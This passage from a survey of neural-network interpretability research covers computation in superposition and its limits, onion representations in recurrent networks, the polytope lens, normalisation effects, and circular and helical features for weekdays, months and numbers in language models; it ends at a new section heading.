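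Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks and found that the results depended strongly on the loss function. When the networks were trained with squared error, some feature was unreadable in the worst case even with only one feature active. When they were trained with the fourth power of the error, the number of features that could be active before this happened rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks got wider.

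### Computing new features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. The absolute-value experiment showed that a small network can learn to use the same neurons to compute several features, and later work has calculated the limits of this sharing. Most of that work uses a simple task in which features are either on or off and the network computes the AND of pairs of them, such as "this text is in French and is a question".

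One ReLU neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when a and b are both 1. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own neuron. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of A and B, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

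Suppose each neuron is connected to a random tenth of the features, and the readout for "A and B" averages the neurons connected to both. If A and B are the only active features, every neuron in the average produces 1, so the readout is correctly 1. If A and C are active instead, a neuron in the average fires only if it is also connected to C. About a tenth of them are, so the readout is about 0.1 when it should be 0. Connecting each neuron to fewer features reduces this error, but the network then needs more neurons so that enough of them are connected to both A and B.

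For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed to make every AND readable grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. These savings appear only at enormous sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that when the inputs are not in superposition, the logarithmic factor is already about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that random weights are enough to make all the ANDs readable from a sufficiently wide layer. This could help explain the apparently useless XORs that Marks found in Llama-2-13B, because the XOR of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b). But Marks did not find the XORs with probes after shuffling the model's weights, so random computation can't be the whole explanation.

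A probe may be able to detect two features that the next layer cannot combine. A threshold can perfectly separate the readouts for "present" and "absent" even when they are arbitrarily close together. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some such cases, no MLP layer can make the AND of two features separable. Their constructions therefore require each readout to be close to 0 or 1.

### A limit on computation

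Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. They consider a fixed architecture whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. The weights must encode which list was chosen. Even if we fix a million ANDs and vary only their order, identifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires 2.3 million weights, or a square layer of about 1,500 neurons.

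In general, computing M features in this way takes at least about √(M log M) neurons when the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed. A network with n neurons per layer can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with n. The limit holds even for networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to it, using about √M·log M neurons for inputs with at most two active features.

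The random-subset network makes about m²/2 ANDs readable with roughly √m neurons. This is consistent with the limit because the network always computes the same ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify a choice. Any choice among them happens later, in the readout weights, which the neuron count doesn't include. Adler and Shavit's limit likewise applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list, and a network for one regular task can be much smaller.

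A layer can also compute ANDs directly from the stored features, with a separate threshold neuron for each pair. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions the stored vector then needs, for random directions and random inputs. For 50 active features out of a million, their formulas give between 9,300 and 14,200 dimensions, depending on the choice of bias and on how strictly they limit errors. This is not much more than the 7,600 that were enough to read the features themselves. The stored vector can therefore support a huge number of ANDs, and the main requirement is enough neurons to compute them.

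Computing in several steps is harder because errors can build up. Hänni and colleagues propose alternating layers that compute with layers that clean up the stored features. They estimate that a network of width d could then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, or roughly 30,000 for a network of width 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that this estimate rests on only a proof sketch. Adler and Shavit's network avoids this buildup of errors by recovering its outputs exactly at every step, partly by routing inputs through groups of neurons assigned to particular outputs. The same method was later found in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

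## Onion representations: a recurrent network that stores by magnitude

Elhage and colleagues designed their packing scheme by hand and suspected that such codes would be hard to learn through training. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a related code in networks trained in the ordinary way. The networks had to repeat lists of tokens, and the smallest ones stored the token at each position using a different order of magnitude. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next one.

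### A list in a single vector

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time, updating a single activation vector, called its state, at each step. Unlike a transformer, which can access earlier tokens through attention, it has only this state to carry information about them.

The networks in this experiment were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, along with a list of gate values z between 0 and 1. It then updates each entry of the state:

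new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × u

An entry keeps its old value if its gate is 0 and takes the candidate's value if its gate is 1. A second set of gates controls how much the old state influences the candidate u.

Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 48 to 1,024 state entries on a million lists, each containing one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 possibilities. After a marker, the network had to repeat the list in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. When the marker arrives, the state is the network's only record of the list, so it must encode both the tokens and their order.

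### Three guesses about position

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the network uses a linear code with a separate subspace, or set of directions, for each position. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied a position's coordinates from the state for one list into the state for another. If the guess was right, copying the third position's coordinates from a list with "f" in third place into the state for "b d a c" should make the network produce "b d f c".

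This worked for the two largest sizes but hardly ever for the small ones. The next guess was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, each pair in its own subspace. Pairs are useful because the network receives "b" as input after producing it, and can then look up the stored pair that begins with "b". This explained the medium-sized networks, although lists with repeated tokens must require more than pairs.

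Csordás and colleagues based their third guess on how the gates behaved. In the network with 1,024 entries, individual gates closed sharply at particular positions, which froze different parts of the state at different times. In the network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network added each new token to the whole state at a smaller scale than the last. The researchers therefore learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position. To replace token A with token B, they added s(E_B − E_A) to the state.

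| State entries | Lists repeated correctly | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last three columns show how often each intervention made the network produce exactly the intended list. When Csordás and colleagues turned off the scale's exponential decay, the onion intervention's accuracy fell to 21%.

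The onion intervention also works on the large networks, even though those have a subspace for each position. It learns a separate scale for every state entry, so it can imitate gates that close at different times by making entries decay at different rates. Its success alone is therefore weak evidence for an onion code. The failure of the linear interventions is stronger evidence, provided they can detect linear codes in small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. In networks with 64 state entries, the pair intervention worked on 95% of lists.

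### Peeling off three tokens

Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and three positions with the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state for the list B, A, B is

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The second entry is larger, so the first token is B. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), where the first entry is larger, so the next token is A. Subtracting 0.1 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), so the last token is B.

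No linear readout can recover the second token directly. The two entries always sum to 1.11, so any weighted sum of them depends only on their difference. If we ignore the third token's tiny contribution, the difference is 1.1 for lists that begin A, A; 0.9 for A, B; −0.9 for B, A; and −1.1 for B, B. The second token alternates between A and B as the difference falls, so no single threshold can separate them.

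Subspaces fail for the same reason. Changing the first token from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and making the same change to the second token moves it by (−0.1, 0.1). Any subspace that captures the second change also captures the first, ten times as strongly, so an experimenter who copies the second token's subspace from another list will copy the first token too.

The storage step still fits part of the formula for a linear representation, and only the reading step is nonlinear. "A is in second place" always adds the same vector, 0.1 × A, and the state is the sum of such vectors. But "A is in first place" adds a longer vector in the same direction, so the distance along that direction does not give the value of either feature.

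The onion representation is also easier to learn than the packing scheme. Tokens are already discrete, so a GRU only has to scale them, whereas the packing scheme had to round a continuous value with steep ramps before storing it.

The scales need not differ by a factor of ten. If each scale is less than half the one before, all the later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model with a factor of 0.4, trained only its token vectors and output weights, and got perfect accuracy in all five training runs. At that factor, the ninth token's scale is only 0.0007, so storing it requires high numerical precision. Yet the GRUs learned onion codes easily even with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries store redundant copies, which together preserve more detail than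 any single copy.

### Why the smallest networks did this

Csordás and colleagues partly attribute the onion to a shortage of dimensions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a linear code must distinguish 270 combinations of token and position, whereas an onion needs only 30 token directions.

But 64 dimensions were enough for a linear code. The 64-entry network that did not receive its own outputs solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of complete lists from its state. At 48 entries, the network without this feedback did not learn the task well, while the one with it reached 95%. Saving dimensions was therefore essential only at the smallest size, if at all. At 64 entries, how the network reads its memory seems to matter more.

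Feedback makes peeling possible because the network can subtract each token after producing it. When Csordás and colleagues trained new decoders on the 64-entry onion networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of lists and a nonlinear probe 4%. A GRU decoder recovered 25% of lists without feedback and 98% with it.

The toy example suggests why reading all the tokens at once is hard. Along the line of differences, a decoder needs one threshold to read the first token, three for the second and seven for the third. It would need 511 for the ninth, whereas a decoder that peels off one token at a time needs one comparison per step.

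GRUs can also produce this scaling with their existing gates. If the candidate vector depends only on the new token, and the gates are 1, 0.29 and 0.10 for three successive tokens, then the tokens' scales in the state after the third step are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each about 0.4 times the one before. The larger networks use the same gates to separate positions by closing different entries at different times. That takes more dimensions but lets a decoder read any position directly. In an onion representation, a decoder can't read the seventh token until it has removed the first six. Csordás and colleagues therefore expect onions to suit lists that a network recalls in order or in reverse, but not memories that it must search in an arbitrary order.

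### Longer lists and other memories

Numerical precision limits how many tokens an onion representation can store. If each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the previous one, the hundredth token would have less than 10⁻³⁹ times the scale of the first. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tests the opposite approach, a recurrent network that shifts each input into its own part of the state. The state must grow in proportion to the sequence length, but the network solved a copying task with delays of 100 and 250 steps, while standard recurrent networks with equally large states failed.

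An onion also depends on the items being discrete. A decoder that recognises token A can subtract exactly A, but if it estimates a continuous value with an error of 0.05, the leftover error is half the size of the next layer in the toy code. This may help explain why *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found a different shape in networks that had to remember two angles in order. Their states lay on a curved torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, with each angle corresponding to a different direction around it.

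The timing of the output matters too. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which a recurrent network must output each feature a fixed number of steps after it appears. With five features and a delay of three steps, the state must track 20 combinations of feature and age. New features keep arriving during the delay, so if the state fades over time, the feature due next would be the faintest layer. When more features competed for a two-dimensional state, the networks tended to keep a feature at every age or drop it altogether.

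### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), two years before the onion result, that scale can carry meaning in any network with ReLU neurons. Each neuron is on in one part of activation space and off in another, and the boundaries between these parts divide the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons stay on, so the later layers act as a linear function plus a constant. Crossing a boundary changes that function.

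Suppose x is the distance along some direction, and two later neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 2). At x = 1 their outputs are (1, 0), and at x = 4 they are (4, 2), which points in a different direction. Stretching the input has changed which features the next layer represents. ReLU neurons without constants like the −2 would only stretch the output. Black and colleagues showed the effect in InceptionV1 by scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, which the network then classified as a cheetah.

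A direction may therefore keep the same meaning only over a certain range of lengths. Black and colleagues tested whether polytope boundaries mark that range, and found only partial support. Boundaries were densest about halfway between an activation vector and the origin. But when they scaled vectors up, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse.

Their other evidence was also mixed. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and this difference was absent in an untrained network. But many directions they found in GPT-2 small and InceptionV1 kept largely the same meaning across polytopes, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues had no way to break the polytopes down into separate, understandable features.

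The lens fits the onion representation well. ReLU neurons with thresholds at 1, 0 and −1 on the line of differences could read the second token in the toy code, because the same direction means different things in the intervals between those thresholds.

### What normalisation does to scale

Most modern transformers normalise the activation vector before each attention or MLP layer. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so h and 2h give the layer the same input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes the residual stream's overall magnitude as "close to free" in the forward direction.

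Normalisation prevents the network's next layer from reading a value stored in the vector's overall length. An onion representation still works because its scales are relative to one another. Dividing (0.1, 1.01) by any positive number leaves the second entry about ten times the first. Normalisation can even help with peeling, because it enlarges what remains after the decoder removes the first token, so the same classifier can read the next token. Csordás and colleagues included a normalisation step in their peeling probe's classifier and found that this step greatly sped up training.

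But Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that normalisation makes the parts of a vector affect one another. Suppose one part of the vector stores a token's position and has length 3, and a second part, at right angles to the first, stores the token's type and has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 shrinks the position part to 0.6. If the type part had length 2.25 instead, scaling would shrink the position part to 0.8, even though the token's position is the same.

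Menary and colleagues prove that attention can read such parts independently only if each part has a constant length and all the parts are at right angles to each other. A plane could then store an angle but not also a distance. Taken strictly, this condition would also rule out ordinary linear features that vary in strength, so real models presumably work despite some interference. When Menary and colleagues changed the lengths by up to about 10% in models trained on addition, attention moved to the wrong token about 1% of the time. The toy onion's length varies by a similar amount, from 1.01 for A, B, B to 1.11 for A, A, A.

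Very large entries cause a more extreme version of this problem. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) explains that one such entry increases the number that normalisation divides by. If 999 entries have size 1 and one has size 100, normalisation shrinks the 999 to about 0.3 each. A faint layer of an onion would shrink with them, though its size relative to the other layers would stay the same.

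Interference is probably a bigger problem for onion representations in a transformer than in the GRUs, which had almost nothing to store except the list. A false signal of about 0.1, as in the earlier example of ten active features, would obscure an onion layer stored at 0.01.

Transformers also have less need for onion codes, because attention can fetch the seventh token of a list without first removing the six others. Csordás and colleagues still suspect that onion codes could emerge in transformers, because large language models must fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream. They did not test this, and Lee and colleagues list no onion code in a transformer.

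### Looking for magnitude codes in larger models

Several recent experiments have tested whether language models store information in the length of the activation vector. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes did about as well on vectors scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance. But length did affect steering. After a strong push towards a concept, making the vector 20% longer than the original kept the model's text more fluent.

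Some models have more room for a length code than others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that vector lengths vary little, so vectors differ mostly in direction. Aparin and Gaintseva also found little variation in length in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found a larger role for length. They moved activation vectors in Pythia-410M by equal distances, either rotating them or changing their length. For the smallest moves, rotation raised the model's loss 43 times as much as changing length did. But for larger moves, changing length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

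Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deep a word lies in the sentence's grammatical structure. But the correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Another explanation is that changing the stream's length changes the relative weight of what later layers add to it. If the length doubles, an addition of the same size counts for half as much. This could hurt agreement even if length stored no grammatical information. The results also differed between architectures. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

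There is clearer evidence that models use length to control confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that lengthen the residual stream in directions with almost no direct effect on the next word. The final normalisation then shrinks everything else in the stream, which reduces the differences between the words' scores. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, the model favours the first by about 7.4 to 1. Halving both scores reduces the odds to 2.7 to 1 without changing the order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that these neurons persist in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, but can no longer control confidence in this way. Unlike an onion, which stores a list of separate items, this mechanism controls one overall quantity.

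None of these experiments would detect an onion, because they test the length of the whole vector. Scaling a vector to length 1 preserves the relative sizes of an onion's layers. A better test would be to learn a vector for each token and a scale for each position, as Csordás and colleagues did, and then check whether changing one layer changes only the corresponding token.

Recurrent models are a more natural place to look for onion codes than transformers. Mamba, a modern recurrent architecture for language, compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence on this state decays exponentially with distance. This gives positions different scales, with the latest token, rather than the first, at the largest scale. But exponential decay alone doesn't show that tokens at different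 positions share directions or that the model reads them by peeling, and an onion code requires both.

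## Days of the week on a circle: features that need more than one direction

Large language models also have features that need more than one direction, though these are less extreme exceptions than onion representations. The best-studied examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which lie in order around circles in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025) found these circles in several models and tested whether two of the models use them to answer questions about dates.

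### Adding days by rotation

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees.

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
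| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

To add three days, we rotate by three steps, or 154.3 degrees. This takes Friday from 205.7 to 360 degrees, which is Monday. In coordinates, rotating the point (c, s) by an angle φ gives

(c·cos φ − s·sin φ, s·cos φ + c·sin φ)

For a shift of three days, cos φ is −0.90 and sin φ is 0.43, so Friday's position becomes (0.81 + 0.19, 0.39 − 0.39) = (1, 0). A later layer can identify the answer by taking the dot product of this point with each day's position. The result is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest.

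Adding days would be harder if the network stored them along a single direction instead of on a circle. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, Friday plus three days is 7, and the network needs another nonlinear step to turn 7 into 0, which is Monday. Seven perpendicular directions would solve that problem and separate the days more clearly, but they take up seven dimensions, while the circle takes up two.

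Rotation also requires neurons when the number of days varies from one question to the next. The network then has to multiply the day's coordinates by the cosine and sine for that number, and weighted sums can't multiply two changing quantities.

### When a feature can't be split

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so finding a plane is not enough to show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the inputs. They call it reducible if we can rotate and shift those numbers so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of these ways:

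- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The feature is then separable. The latitude and longitude of places are an example.
- The values fall into two sets that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. The feature is then a mixture. An example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction.

A feature that we can't split in either way is irreducible.

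The weekday circle is not separable, because the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1. On a strict reading of the mixture condition, however, even a perfect weekday circle is a mixture, because a straight line through any two of the seven points contains two-sevenths of the values. Real activations are also too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced both conditions with scores.

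The separability score is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share at any of 1,000 rotations of the plane. The mixture score is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability score and a low mixture score.

The weekday feature in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 47.5%. An artificial irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and 18%, while an artificial mixture scored 0.37 bits and 64%. The weekday feature falls between the two on both measures, so it is irreducible only to a degree.

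### Circles among the autoencoder directions

Sparse autoencoders tend to split a circle among many latents, so Engels and colleagues could use them to search for multidimensional features. They grouped latents whose dictionary vectors pointed in similar directions, then reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time. If a group covers a circle, its reconstructions should lie on that circle.

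Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the search found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The scores are only a rough guide, since another way of combining them moved the months down to 105th. In Mistral 7B, the search found circles for days and months.

They found few other examples that they could interpret. They didn't know whether their method had missed some, whether most such features have more than two dimensions, or whether there aren't many.

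### Moving the model from one day to another

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

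In the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation vector for the named day onto a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. This is a demanding test because the position on the circle is the only information about the day left in that vector.

In the early layers, the change worked almost as well as copying the entire vector from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane from the autoencoder search instead of the probe's, the gap was 2.01. The autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6, with a gap of 2.32, whereas the probe from layer 8 left the two answers with equal scores there. So even without labels for the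 days, the search had found a plane that the model uses.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to places inside and outside the circle that no real day occupies, and Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. In another experiment, the activation vector for "very early on" a given day shifted towards the previous day, and the vector for "very late on" that day shifted towards the next. The circle therefore has meaningful positions between the days, which seven unrelated directions would not explain.

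### Numbers on a helix

Numbers don't repeat after seven or twelve steps, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in their representations too. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, each model represents a number a by weighted sums of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

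The first term is a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. Each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

Each circle works like a clock with one hand. For 27, the hand with period 10 is seven-tenths of the way round, and the hand with period 100 is 27 hundredths of the way round. Adding 15 moves the first hand by five-tenths, past the top to two-tenths, and moves the second to 42 hundredths. Together the hands give 42, and the first hand gives the last digit. Researchers call this method of addition the Clock algorithm.

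Circles with short periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart than a line does. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are evenly spaced along a line of length 2, neighbours are 0.02 apart. On a circle of diameter 2 with period 10, they are 0.62 apart, so it takes about 30 times as much noise to confuse them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use the Clock algorithm for this reason, and report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add much less accurately with the line alone.

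They tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation vector with the one their formula gives for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the layer where it worked best. For comparison, they tried replacing the vector with the right number's real activation vector, its top nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms.

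| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix achieves 86% of the real vector's effect for addition but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5, where the principal components do better. The representation of numbers therefore probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

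In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The model can still solve 80% of the sums when all but about 1% of its neurons are held at their average values. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the remaining neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

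The researchers suspect that the neurons use the rotation formula above, but they could not isolate the multiplication, so this account still lacks its central step. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

### Fourteen months make February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The paper was testing a different method, suggested by the weekday circles and the Clock algorithm together, in which a model adds three days by turning the weekday circle.

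The model adds the two numbers at the final token in layer 18. The month circle is present at the word "August" throughout, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

Feucht and colleagues then transferred sums between tasks. When they copied the part of the activation vector that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The transfer worked in more than 60% of cases, counting both answers. Sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers. Both correspond to September, so a circle with twelve positions could not have distinguished them.

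The model's mistakes fit this explanation, since most of them occurred when the answer passed the end of the year, as in "two months after December". Converting a sum above 12 takes an extra step, whereas a rotation would be no harder there than anywhere else.

These results don't contradict the earlier interventions, which changed the day at the word that named it. The model can get the starting day from the circle even if it does the addition elsewhere. The results do weaken the claim by Engels and colleagues that the weekday and month circles are the basic unit of computation for these questions. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that add time. They also didn't work out how the model converts 14 into February.

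The addition itself still uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of the addition, whether for months, weekdays, hours or ordinary numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and in about 17 of the 28, one depends on the starting month or day and the other on the amount to add. This may be part of the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find.

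### Where the circles come from

If Llama doesn't rotate the month circle to add months, the circle needs another explanation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so June and July appear together about as often as December and January.

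GloVe's derivation showed that word vectors learn these relationships as dot products. The vectors for the months therefore need an arrangement that looks the same when every month moves forward by one and that keeps neighbouring months closest together. A circle meets both conditions, whereas a line would put January and December at opposite ends. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces coordinates that vary as sines and cosines. They found the predicted circle in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia, even though those vectors were not trained to answer questions about dates.

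The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the season, and their relationships to the months preserve the months' order. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why some language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

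The theory also predicts that the months don't lie exactly in a plane. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap between two months, a second pair of coordinates goes around a circle twice a year, with at least half the amplitude of the first pair. The familiar circle is then the projection of the full shape onto the two directions in which it is widest.

### What the circles refute

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line, and the other is that activation vectors are sums of a few features. They reject only the first. In their revised version, the activation vector is

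V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers and each V is a grid of weights that places it in its own small subspace. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the list has one entry. They prove that the number of subspaces that fit with little overlap still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although their guarantee is much weaker for larger subspaces.

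The first version of the paper had a broader title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). That title started a discussion about whether "multidimensional" and "nonlinear" mean the same thing, so Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally". They now describe the circles as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but nonlinear in that one dimension is not enough.

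Elhage and colleagues had anticipated the question. *Toy Models of Superposition* refers readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", but they never published it. Chris Olah, a co-author, admitted this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and gave an answer there.

Olah argues that the original definition confused the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Features behave linearly if a model combines them by adding their vectors, and if lengthening a vector strengthens its feature without changing what it means. Olah thinks this property matters much more, because most interpretability methods would need only small changes to handle multidimensional features, but researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling failed.

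A circle can meet both conditions because each day has its own ray from the centre, distance along the ray gives the strength, and changing the day changes the angle. The experiment with points inside and outside the circle supports this, because Mistral's answer depended on the angle. In GPT-2, the circles also grow with the strength of the feature and form a cone, which is the shape such rays would make.

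The conditions rule out other codes, such as the onion representation, which fails the scaling condition because shrinking a token's vector changes its place in the list. The number helix is harder to classify. Halving the vector for 80 moves it to 40 on the straight line but leaves its angles on the circles unchanged, so it isn't obvious that the result is a weaker 80.

### The case for calling them nonlinear

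Lee and colleagues list the circles and the number helix as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark also present the helix as evidence against its strongest form. On this reading, the hypothesis was specific enough to test, and these results show that it is wrong.

The narrower definition is worth keeping because any seven points fit in a flat space of six dimensions. A hypothesis that only requires a feature to lie in some flat subspace can therefore hardly fail for the days of the week. It is informative only if it also limits the number of dimensions or, like Olah's, constrains how vectors in the subspace behave. Otherwise it becomes as hard to refute as it was in the Othello case, where researchers could keep searching for better features.

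The circle also limits what a single weighted sum can read. With a suitable threshold, a weighted sum can pick out any unbroken run of days, such as the weekend. It can't pick out just Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because a straight cut through the circle leaves an unbroken run of days on each side. It also can't return the day's number from 1 to 7, because its value must rise and then fall as the point moves around the circle. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, would let a weighted sum pick out any combination of days.

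### What depends on the choice

A probe can find the same things under either definition. A researcher who only wants to know whether a text mentions Wednesday can look for Wednesday's ray, which is a direction like any other. Olah points out that probing and steering results therefore remain evidence for linearity in the sense of addition and scaling.

The choice matters more for someone who wants a complete list of a model's features. The weekday circle is one entry if features can have several dimensions, but seven if every feature must be one direction, or more if we count "late on Tuesday" separately. Listing the days separately also doesn't show that they form a cycle. Olah suggests treating a set of directions as one feature when the positions between them are meaningful, as they are for early and late parts of a day.

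The circle also affects how researchers should steer the model. Suppose the model currently represents Monday, at (1, 0), and a researcher tries to change this to Wednesday by adding Wednesday's vector, (−0.22, 0.97). The sum, (0.78, 0.97), lies at 51.4 degrees, the angle for Tuesday. Adding vectors works for combining separate features, such as "Monday" and "in French", but adding two days gives an angle halfway between them. The researcher has to remove Monday first or rotate the point, and can know this only after recognising that the two directions belong to one circle.

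## Counting characters in a line: why a network would bend a number line

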